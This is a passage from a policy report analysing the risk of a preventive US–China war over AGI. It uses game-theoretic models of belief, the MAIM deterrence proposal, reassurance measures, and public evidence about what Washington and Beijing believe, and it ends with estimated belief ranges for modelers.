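| 2 | 94 percent | 25 percent |
| 4 | 99.6 percent | 84 percent |

The first breakthrough widens the gap between the two capitals' estimates from 48 points to about 72. Beijing eventually comes to agree, but if a crisis arrives after the second breakthrough, their estimates will be far apart even though both have seen the same evidence. If Beijing thought these breakthroughs did not affect military power, its estimate would never change.

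Game theorists call a starting belief a prior. Most of their models give all players the same prior, so only private information can make them disagree. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, Smith and Stam (2004) dropped this assumption and modeled two nations with different priors about which of them would win a war fought to the finish. The nations learn who is stronger by fighting, and their later disputes are less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one. For two nuclear powers, learning this way would probably be too destructive.

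Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that different priors explain very little. They ask where a difference in belief could come from, if not from education, culture or experience, and compare the explanation to saying that nations fight because they like to. They also show that a shared prior allows more disagreement than Smith and Stam supposed. One of their examples has six equally likely situations, and country A would win a war in situations 1 and 2. The true situation is 2. Country A has narrowed the possibilities to 2, 5 and 6, and country B has narrowed them to 2, 3 and 5, so both give A a one in three chance of winning. Then both learn that the situation is not 3, and this makes them disagree. A had already ruled out 3, so its estimate stays the same, but B's rises to one in two. If they pooled everything they knew, only 2 and 5 would remain, and they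 would agree again.

In *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, Smith and Stam (2006) defend their approach as a useful way to study how rational opponents with different beliefs might settle their differences through war. For AGI, their practical argument seems stronger than Fey and Ramsay's. Delaney and the commenter who disagreed with him about decisive advantage presumably had no secret intelligence, yet their estimates were far apart. Fey and Ramsay could count each person's training and experience as private information. But nobody can convey a career's experience in a briefing, so this kind of disagreement will outlast most exchanges of information, however it arose.

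### Mutual optimism

One traditional explanation for war is mutual optimism, in which both governments expect to do better by fighting than by settling. Fey and Ramsay (2007) challenge it in *Mutual Optimism and War* with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to bet, the higher number wins and both players pay a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

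A naive player would bet with a 4, 5 or 6. But Alice can work out that Bob won't bet with a 3 or less, so if she has a 4, the best she can hope for is a tie, which would lose her the fee. Bob reasons the same way, so neither bets with a 4. A 5 can then do no better than tie, and once they rule out betting with a 5, the same is true of a 6, so they never bet, whatever their numbers are.

Fey and Ramsay prove that the same reasoning rules out war through mutual optimism when war requires both governments to choose it, either can settle instead, both know that war is wasteful, and they share a prior. Each government should then take its opponent's willingness to fight as a sign that the opponent is stronger than it looked. The result still holds if governments have some common failings, such as a tendency to ignore bad news, but it can fail if their priors differ enough.

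A preventive attack violates the condition that both governments must choose to fight, since the target of a missile strike can't decline. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, argue that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. In related work, they find that wars can start even when both sides are pessimistic about winning. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that optimism still causes wars through ordinary bargaining. For example, a government that overrates its army may demand too much, accepting some risk that its rival will fight instead of giving in.

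Whoever is right about wars in general, a modeler shouldn't treat confidence on both sides as the main warning sign for preventive attack, because a government may attack out of desperation, as Japan's did in 1941. The reasoning in the dice game is still useful, because a government that sees its rival spending heavily on AGI should ask what the rival knows. Such inferences gradually reduce the disagreement between the two governments if they share a prior, but otherwise the skeptical one can conclude that its rival is wasting money.

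### Four combinations of belief

The front-runner is the state that is ahead in AI, and the follower is the other state. Each may or may not expect AGI to bring decisive advantage, which gives four combinations of beliefs.

To compare them, suppose a capital sets *L* at 100 if it expects decisive advantage and at 10 if it doesn't. Both capitals think the front-runner has an 80 percent chance of getting AGI first, and an attack by either reduces the attacker's payoff by 20. A capital that expects decisive advantage also protects its laboratories, because it understands why a rival might strike them. This cuts an attack's chance of success from 50 to 20 percent.

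| Who expects decisive advantage | Follower's expected benefit from attacking | Who takes precautions | Who is surprised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 | Both | Neither |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 | Neither | Both, if AGI proves decisive |
| Only the front-runner | 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 | Front-runner | Follower, if AGI proves decisive |
| Only the follower | 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 | Follower | Front-runner, when the attack comes |

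If attacking has a cost of 20, the follower attacks only when it alone expects AGI to give a decisive advantage. When both capitals expect this, the follower has just as much to fear, but the front-runner takes precautions that make an attack less likely to work. Those precautions take time to build. Until they are ready, the follower's expected benefit from attacking is still 40, and if it sees them being built, it may decide to strike before they are finished.

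If neither capital expects much from AGI, neither has a motive to attack over it, but both leave their data centers exposed. A single striking event could change minds in both capitals within weeks, far sooner than either country could protect its data centers. The follower would then want to attack when the front-runner was least ready.

When only the front-runner expects a decisive advantage, it spends money guarding against an attack that the follower has no wish to make. The follower is peaceful because it doesn't foresee that advantage, and it may find out too late to act. The front-runner's behavior could also reveal what it expects. If Washington nationalized its AI laboratories and moved them under mountains, officials in Beijing would probably wonder why.

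That combination is less peaceful if the race is close. In the table's scenario, the follower has a 20 percent chance of getting AGI first, so the front-runner would gain 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 by attacking, which is not enough to make it attack. At even odds the gain is 25, and the front-runner attacks a follower that has protected nothing.

The follower might be alone in expecting decisive advantage if the front-runner's government regards its AI companies as ordinary businesses, while the follower may regard them as an arm of the state. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. A front-runner that doesn't know it is frightening anyone has no reason to guard its data centers, offer reassurance or warn how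 it would respond to an attack. Without a warning, the follower may underestimate *C*. The front-runner would see the attack as unprovoked and might retaliate much harder than the follower expected.

A modeler who used one average belief for both capitals would miss the difference between the two uneven combinations. In both, the average value of *L* is 55 and the average chance of success is 0.35, so the expected benefit of attacking the front-runner is 0.35 × 0.8 × 55 = 15.4, and the model predicts peace. But the expected benefit based on the follower's own beliefs is 1.6 in one combination and 40 in the other. The modeler needs to know which capital holds which belief and how closely the two capitals' beliefs are correlated.

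### What each capital thinks the other believes

The front-runner's leaders have reason to protect their country if they think the follower's leaders might believe in AGI, even if they don't believe in it themselves. Suppose they consider decisive advantage a fantasy, but know that their country would lose 60 in an attack and that spending 5 on protection would prevent it. Protection is worthwhile if they see more than one chance in twelve (5 divided by 60) that the follower will attack. Their belief about what the follower's leaders believe is a second-order belief, and a model needs a separate parameter for it.

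Second-order beliefs can also make a shared expectation dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each know that their instructor will be late but think nobody else knows, until one of them says it aloud. Two capitals could make the same mistake about each other. If both expect decisive advantage but the front-runner thinks the follower is skeptical, the front-runner will leave its laboratories exposed, and the follower's expected benefit from attacking returns to 40. The peaceful result in the table's top row depends on the front-runner knowing what the follower thinks.

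Officials can easily misjudge a rival government's beliefs about AGI by assuming that it shares their own skepticism or belief. They can also misread how determined the other side is. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might wrongly think China was bluffing about AI. Fear of attack can be harmful even when it is accurate. A government that expects nothing from AGI might still start a war over it by striking first if it is sure that its rival is about to attack.

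### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which relies heavily on second-order beliefs. If a state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert interference in model training and moving up to physical attacks on data centers. No state makes the attempt because each expects its rivals to respond this way.

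The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after a first strike. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) acknowledges that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage before the rival has attacked anyone. MAIM is in effect a threat of preventive attack intended to keep the peace.

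The threat of sabotage is real only if the government making it believes that a rival's superintelligence would endanger its survival, that it would notice the danger in time, and that sabotage would achieve enough to justify the likely response. These are beliefs about *L*, *p*, *q* and *C*. The threat deters only if the other government believes that its rival holds these beliefs and would act on them. The other government must also expect to lose more from sabotage than it could gain by racing, and it must expect that if it holds back, its rival will leave it alone and not race ahead. Under MAIM both governments make the threat and both face it, so each must hold all of these beliefs.

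Delaney's estimates give some idea of how demanding this is. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay the American program by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out its sabotage and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome that matters most for war risk.

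MAIM fits only one of the four combinations, where both capitals expect AGI to give a decisive advantage. If only the follower expects this, its threats are sincere, but the front-runner will probably dismiss them, and the follower must then carry them out or back down. If only the front-runner expects it, it may fear sabotage that the follower isn't planning.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat would be believable even between two worried governments. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold separates acceptable from dangerous progress. A state that had already reached superintelligence might also be able to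 block the attack. Mazarr worries most that two governments committed to attacking on ambiguous evidence would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, and that one would eventually misread what it saw.

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote before Mazarr's essay appeared, in response to an earlier critique by Mazarr and two RAND colleagues. They say that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think sabotage is feasible because the data centers are huge, hot and hard to bury, and their supply chains are fragile. They do propose a red line, the point at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, and they expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years. They add that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack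 could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid.

The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. A government that wants to avoid provoking the United States can leave the grid alone, but one with a large AI industry moves closer to automated research every day as its companies give their models more of the work. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the AI safety research institute MIRI, warns that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. If the two capitals start from different assumptions, one may also think its rival crossed the line last year while the other thinks nobody will reach it for a decade.

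MIRI also finds part of the plan circular. Hendrycks and his coauthors hope that the threat of sabotage will push governments to open their projects to inspection. But the threat is credible only if a government can already see when its rival crosses the line, and it may need the inspections to see that.

The two camps also disagree about a state that races anyway. According to the earlier RAND critique, a state loses about as much by stopping its program as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still be useful, because mild attacks would show that a rival was alarmed before the rival did anything worse, and a state that continued anyway would reveal its intentions. This might correct a front-runner's mistaken second-order belief, but the correction would come through an attack, which is part of what a war-risk estimate is supposed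 to count.

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines promises not to attack, better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and protection for data centers and society. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and thinks leaders will notice and stay calm. But he also writes that perceptions will be "at least as important as reality." If leaders wrongly came to expect a sudden shift, they might act before they noticed that the technology was advancing gradually.

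### Promising not to dominate

Patell and Guest examine demonstrating restraint, a strategy meant to change what a rival believes the United States would do with a decisive advantage. In the formal model in their appendix, the United States is about to gain such an advantage and may be restrained or aggressive. Its rival doesn't know which, and must decide whether to start a preventive war.

Suppose a rival counts domination as a loss of 100 and a preventive war, which would certainly stop the American program, as a loss of 20. The rival then stays at peace if it puts its chance of being dominated below 20 percent. If it is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it needs to be more than 80 percent confident of American restraint. But suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it.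 The rival then puts the chance of a decisive American advantage at 25 percent, and it stays at peace even if it thinks the United States would probably abuse that advantage, as long as it puts the chance of abuse below 80 percent. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint is more promising when rivals are uncertain.

Public promises are the simplest measure, but they work only if the penalty for breaking them is at least as large as the gain. An aggressive government that would gain 200 from domination and lose 30 in reputation will make the promise, wait and break it. Deterring it would take a penalty of at least 200. Voters might not object to breaking a promise to an adversary, and by then foreign governments would have lost most of their means of punishing the breach.

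Spending money to prove good intentions works even less well. If the United States could avoid a war that would cost it 20 by spending 10 to show restraint, a restrained government would gladly do so. An aggressive one would too, because it would avoid the same war and get to dominate everyone afterward. The rival therefore can't tell from the payment which kind of government it faces.

Some other measures would make domination harder or more costly:

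- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI models should behave. Nobody yet knows how to make models obey such rules reliably, or how to prove to a foreign government that no secret model lacks them.
- Congress could tighten its control over covert action and the first use of force, so that a president would find it harder to attack without warning.
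- The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its word, though an aggressive government might take them back by force.
- Engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be able to check this, and such weapons would have to make up much of the American arsenal.

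Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough, but hope that several together might be. They admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today.

Hendrycks and Khoja flatly reject reassurance, writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They say American promises would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks that states could deliberately build trust. The arithmetic partly supports Patell and Guest, because a promise can keep a rival below the point at which it would attack even if the rival remains quite suspicious. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger if the rival is certain that American dominance is coming, because even a small remaining doubt about American intentions could then be enough to cause war.

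Whether reassurance helps also depends on what both sides believe. A follower that already fears domination might welcome reassurance, but a front-runner that sees nothing to fear in AGI won't think to offer it. A front-runner that expects decisive advantage might offer reassurance to a follower that had never worried about AGI. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI-derived weapons could suggest that such weapons are on the way. A measure meant to reassure the rival about American intentions might then make it more afraid of American capabilities.

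### When restraint looks like preparation

Michael Swaine's *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026) describes a crisis simulation he helped organize in the 2010s with American and Chinese participants. It was about a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, not AGI. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the disputed area to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was alarmed, because the carrier was now better protected and still well placed to launch combat operations.

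Both teams saw the carrier move, but they disagreed about what the move meant. Suppose the Chinese participants had started with an even chance that the Americans were preparing to fight. If they thought a government preparing to fight was twice as likely to move the carrier as one seeking calm, the move would have raised their estimate to 67 percent. The Americans expected them to think a government seeking calm was twice as likely to move it, which would have lowered the estimate to 33 percent. The Americans had a false second-order belief about how the Chinese team would interpret the move, and more information about the carrier's position would not have corrected it.

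One simulation can't show how often this happens, but precautions around AI are open to the same misreading. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, since a state planning to race for superintelligence would also protect its data centers. Suppose a follower sets *L* at 40, *p* at 0.8 and the chance of a successful attack at 0.5. Its expected benefit from attacking is 16, which is less than the cost of 20, so it does not attack. The front-runner then hardens its data centers. This cuts the chance of success to 0.3 but convinces the follower that something very important is happening inside, so *L* rises to 90. The expected benefit is now 21.6, which exceeds the cost, so the follower attacks.

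## What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

The examples so far used invented values of *p* and *L*. To estimate the actual risk of war, a modeler needs values for the few people who would decide to attack. These are the president and a few advisers in Washington, and Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, and whichever colleagues he consults in Beijing. They don't publish probabilities, so the modeler has to infer their beliefs from what they and their governments say and do.

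### What each kind of evidence is worth

The table ranks the main kinds of public evidence, starting with the most useful.

| Evidence | What a modeler can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' own words | How the decision-maker describes the stakes | Leaders speak to persuade voters, investors and rivals |
| Spending and regulation | What a government will give up for AI | Very different beliefs can lead to the same policy |
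| Official strategy | What the bureaucracy has agreed to pursue | The leader may not believe it |
| Published intelligence assessments | What a leader has probably heard about the rival | The leader may reject them, and secret versions may differ |
| Interviews and surveys of officials | How people near the leader think | They rarely reach anyone who would decide on war |
| Think-tank writing | Which arguments are in circulation | The writers decide nothing |

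Leaders' own statements come first here only because they come from the people whose beliefs are being estimated. A president who wants support for new data centers will emphasize the AI race whether or not he fears a rival's AGI. Policies that require sacrifices are harder to fake, but many officials shape them for many reasons.

Official strategy can differ from what a leader believes, even when the people around the leader believe in it. The American strategy documents of 2017 and 2018 turned policy toward competition with China. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl said he was not convinced that Donald Trump, then in his first term, believed in them, although the people around him did.

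The table leaves out company heads because they have commercial reasons to describe AGI as close and decisive, and because they would not order an attack. Their claims matter if a leader believes them, but the modeler then needs evidence of what the leader believes.

### American officials

Trump speaks of AI as a race with one winner. In July 2025, he said that America had started the race and was "going to win it" (CIO Dive). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes his more recent remark that "whoever wins AI wins." In his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump stated that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power" (GovCIO, *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*).

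Taken literally, these statements imply a large *L*. But the plan covers innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, and it largely defines winning as having the biggest AI ecosystem, so that other countries buy American systems and follow American standards. Losing that contest would reduce American income and influence over many years, but it would not leave the country at China's mercy.

Later documents use the same vocabulary. The order creating the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, places the United States in a "decisive" race, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security promises "American AI dominance." Officials apply these words to laboratory research, office software and weapons, so a modeler can learn little from them about AGI in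 particular.

Two senior officials have been more specific, and they disagree. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Three months later David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had proved wrong, because competing models were staying close together in performance. Sacks had also told reporters that the administration wanted to win the AI race, so an official can want to win without believing in the rapid takeoff that would make winning decisive.

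Decisions about chips are more informative than speeches because they require giving something up. The Trump administration let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip. A president who thought China might well get AGI first, and that this would be a catastrophe, would probably have refused. Approving the sales would make sense if Trump thought China was far behind, expected less from AGI than his speeches suggest, or wanted Chinese companies to stay dependent on American suppliers. But Washington has also tightened some controls. In November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

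There is more agreement about who is ahead. The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order Trump signed in June, begins by asserting that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers." Sacks put the lead at three to six months in June 2025. That year's public threat assessment by American intelligence agencies said China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, but did not estimate its odds of success. These statements suggest that American leaders think China is fairly unlikely to reach AGI first, although a lead of a few months is short enough that it still could.

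### Advisers and analysts in Washington

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a forum post, quotes the recommendation and points out that such calls assume China is a peer competitor in pursuing AGI, which most experts doubt. The commission has no say over the use of force. But Jacob Helberg, a member who promoted the idea, has since become a senior State Department official, so the proposal is slightly better evidence of the government's beliefs now than when the commission made it.

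Analysts hold a much wider range of views than officials express. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, called future leadership in AGI "mixed and competitive" when judged by infrastructure, because America leads in chips and data centers while China leads in energy. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* denies that China's pursuit of AI dominance is an existential threat, partly because American nuclear deterrence would survive it. Another CSIS paper, *Securing the AGI Laurel*, interprets American chip controls as an attempt to stay ahead in advanced AI. If a modeler treated either CSIS paper as the view of "Washington", the result would depend on which paper they chose.

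The most discussed recent contribution is *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published in August 2026. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already here, rather than forecasting it, and asks what the United States and China would do in four phases: while both pursue it, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both do.

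Stokes is cautious about how much AGI would be worth. A state would still have to convert it into wealth and military power at a cost that compared well with other options, and that might not always work. He still wants the US government to run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) reports that he has in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough, and that the exercise would study options including espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI. American agencies would have to work out which buildings to hit, which weapons to use, and what intelligence would justify striking. Strikes before China had finished the system would be preventive attacks.

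He is not recommending strikes now. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his judgment that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. In terms of the attack condition, he thinks *C* is very high and *L* is uncertain, but a government should know its *q* before it needs it.

The report is weak evidence of what the president believes, since Stokes left government years ago. The idea was also not new, since CNAS (2025) had already described proposals in Washington ranging from an AGI Manhattan Project to military preemption. A White House order for the kind of study Stokes proposes would be better evidence. Whitlark used such orders to judge how seriously Kennedy and Johnson considered attacking China.

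The report may matter more for what people in China think Washington believes. SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, a Taiwanese news story, describes how Hu Xijin, former editor of the state-run Global Times, replied by threatening that China would retaliate with missiles against the American mainland if the United States struck Chinese data centers. Hu holds no office and often goes further than the government. But an American official who takes him seriously should raise *C*, and a Chinese official who thinks Stokes speaks for Washington might start hardening data centers.

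### What Beijing wants from AI

Xi has called AI a strategic technology since at least 2018, when he told the Politburo that it was an important means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition. His fullest recent statement came at another Politburo study session in April 2025. According to the official Chinese account, he wanted AI development to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications," admitted that China had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, and said that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities.

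These remarks are better evidence of Xi's beliefs than most of his speeches because he was addressing the party's own leadership, although officials edited the account before releasing it. Xi sounds as if he cares a great deal about AI, but not as if he expects a single system to decide the contest between the great powers.

Chinese policy has the same emphasis. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent of their potential market by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. JPMorganChase contrasts American investment at the frontier with China's preference for rapid adoption and cheap, "good enough" open models. Xi has even worried about too much enthusiasm, asking in July 2025 whether every province needed to build industries in AI, computing power and electric cars.

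Chinese-language sources support Delaney's impression that influential people in China are skeptical of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), by William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University, reviews Chinese-language papers and statements. It cites prominent researchers who thought these models lacked real understanding and who preferred systems modeled on the brain or trained through a body in the physical world. If Xi hears mainly from such skeptics, he may discount American progress because he thinks American companies are taking the wrong approach.

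People who doubt language models can still take AGI seriously, however. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is a well-known critic of the language-model approach, but in 2023 he urged the government to give AGI the same importance it once gave its nuclear weapons and first satellite. If American language models kept improving until advisers like Zhu changed their minds about them, Xi's estimate of American progress could rise very quickly, because these advisers already think AGI matters.

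### A fast follower by choice or by necessity

Some analysts think China is content to be a fast follower, a country that lets others pay for discoveries and then copies them cheaply. If they are right, a modeler can infer a lot about *L*, because the strategy makes sense only if the leader's head start is short. In the earlier formula, a rival's total and immediate dominance counted as a loss of 100 if it lasted ten years. If Xi expects China to catch up within a year, the loss is at most 10. He could then be confident that the United States will get AGI first and still see little reason to attack.

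A worried government without enough chips would behave in much the same way, building efficient models and pushing adoption because it could not compete at the frontier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the direction of Chinese AI both to Beijing's policy and to constraints on the industry. Chinese laboratories also innovate as well as copy. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the China specialist Kyle Chan described new designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot that let models handle long texts with much less computing power.

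Chip policy helps a little to distinguish between the two explanations. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Beijing has told data center operators to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers. It has also told AI laboratories to run models on Chinese chips, while considering whether to let the laboratories use Nvidia's H200 for advanced research. A government that expected to lose everything within two years would presumably take every good chip it could buy. Beijing seems to be planning for a longer contest, though it may also fear relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

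### Why Xi may fear AGI more than his policies suggest

The best reason to expect a high *L* in Beijing is Xi's view of history. In a 2016 speech to Chinese scientists, he said that China had repeatedly missed technological revolutions after the start of the modern era and had fallen from a world power to a country that others could bully. A leader who believes this would have reason to fear coming second in AGI if he decided it was another such revolution, even if he had never read *Situational Awareness*.

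Chinese party and military institutions have been paying attention to AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so it is unclear how much the Politburo meant by it. PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, has run an article on how AGI would affect war. Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Stokes thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, although it is "not the North Star" for Chinese AI as it is for Silicon Valley.

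Unlike Washington, Beijing also has a domestic reason to fear AGI. Lonergan observes that China considers AI's dangers to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Even an American AGI that could not threaten China's nuclear forces might frighten Xi if he thought it could turn Chinese citizens against the party.

Chinese company heads talk about AGI much as American ones do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal, and Alibaba's head said in 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. Xi met Liang and other executives in February 2025 and could have heard their views on AGI then, but the meeting is poor evidence that they persuaded him.

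A secret state program would be much stronger evidence. Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a huge military complex near Beijing could be hiding one. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities at the site, but adds that China would conceal them if they existed. American officials reasoned similarly about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Unless somebody finds the power lines or cooling equipment that such facilities would need, this suspicion should barely change a modeler's estimate of Xi's beliefs.

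### The September 2026 meeting

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments had by then held a first AI discussion as part of their trade talks.

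At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh, after tariffs and drug enforcement. The two militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

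The two leaders emphasized different things in public. The Chinese account of the meeting called for the countries to prevent misuse of AI together and affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control." *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump meant to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is." *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down.

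They also used different names for the technology. Trump had renamed AI "super intelligence," and he wrote after the state dinner that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Yet Xinhua's list calls the new talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," while the American version calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." Xi may just have been polite. If American officials mistook that for agreement, they could make the same mistake on more important matters.

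Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence" is very weak evidence that he now expects superintelligence. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to work out a legal definition after choosing the name. Suppose a modeler gives a 30 percent chance that Trump expects AGI to bring decisive advantage, and thinks the probability that he would have ordered the change is 60 percent if he does and 50 percent if he doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the order raises the modeler's estimate only to 34 percent.

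The agreement shows that both governments see some danger in AI and want to discuss it. Lonergan compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which made accidents and misunderstandings less likely. The agreement has no means of verification or enforcement and does not change the balance of power. A hotline would not deter a leader who planned a preventive attack, and voluntary incident reports would reveal little about a rival's AGI to a leader who feared it. The talks have continued, and on November 11 Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun.

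### Whether this year's advances have changed official views

The clearest change is in Washington's attitude to releasing powerful models. In 2025 Trump scrapped the previous administration's AI rules. In June 2026 he signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. The order is mainly about cybersecurity, so officials presumably now think a new model could do serious damage to American networks. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts specified 90 days. The final version is voluntary, and in it the administration still claims credit for avoiding burdensome regulation.

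This is evidence of greater concern about what AI can do now, but it doesn't establish that Trump expects AGI soon or thinks it would give China a decisive advantage. An official could worry about hackers with better tools without expecting AI to change anything else in world politics.

The new channel for incidents is Beijing's most visible step. But the two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi's insistence on human control in September 2026 continues that position. Stokes's judgment that AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda is a better sign of change, but it is an outside analyst's reading of the government as a whole, and evidence that Xi has raised his own estimates is much harder to find.

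Official views may be lagging behind the technology, as European opinion of Russia lagged behind the facts before 1914. Officials may also have changed their minds in private, and a leader who came to fear a rival's AGI would have good reasons not to say so.

### Ranges for a model

The ranges below are this report's judgment of what the current leaders believe, as of December 2026. Stakes belief is *L*, on the earlier scale where 100 means losing everything at once and for good. Progress belief is the leader's probability that the rival will reach AGI first and do so by the end of 2030. "Moderate" confidence means about a 75% chance that the leader's true value lies within the range, and "low" means about a 50% chance.

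| Capital | Belief | Range | Confidence | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Stakes, if China has AGI first | 25–75 | Low | Talk of a decisive race, against sales of advanced chips |
| Washington | Progress, China first by 2030 | 2–20 percent | Moderate | Officials consistently see an American lead, though a short one |
| Beijing | Stakes, if the United States has AGI first | 10–70 | Low | Emphasis on adoption, against Xi's view of missed revolutions |
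| Beijing | Progress, United States first by 2030 | 15–70 percent | Low | China trails at the frontier, but its scientists doubt language models |

The progress ranges differ so much mainly because both governments seem to think the United States is ahead. Beijing's range is also wide because Xi could accept that American companies have the best models and still think AGI is decades away.

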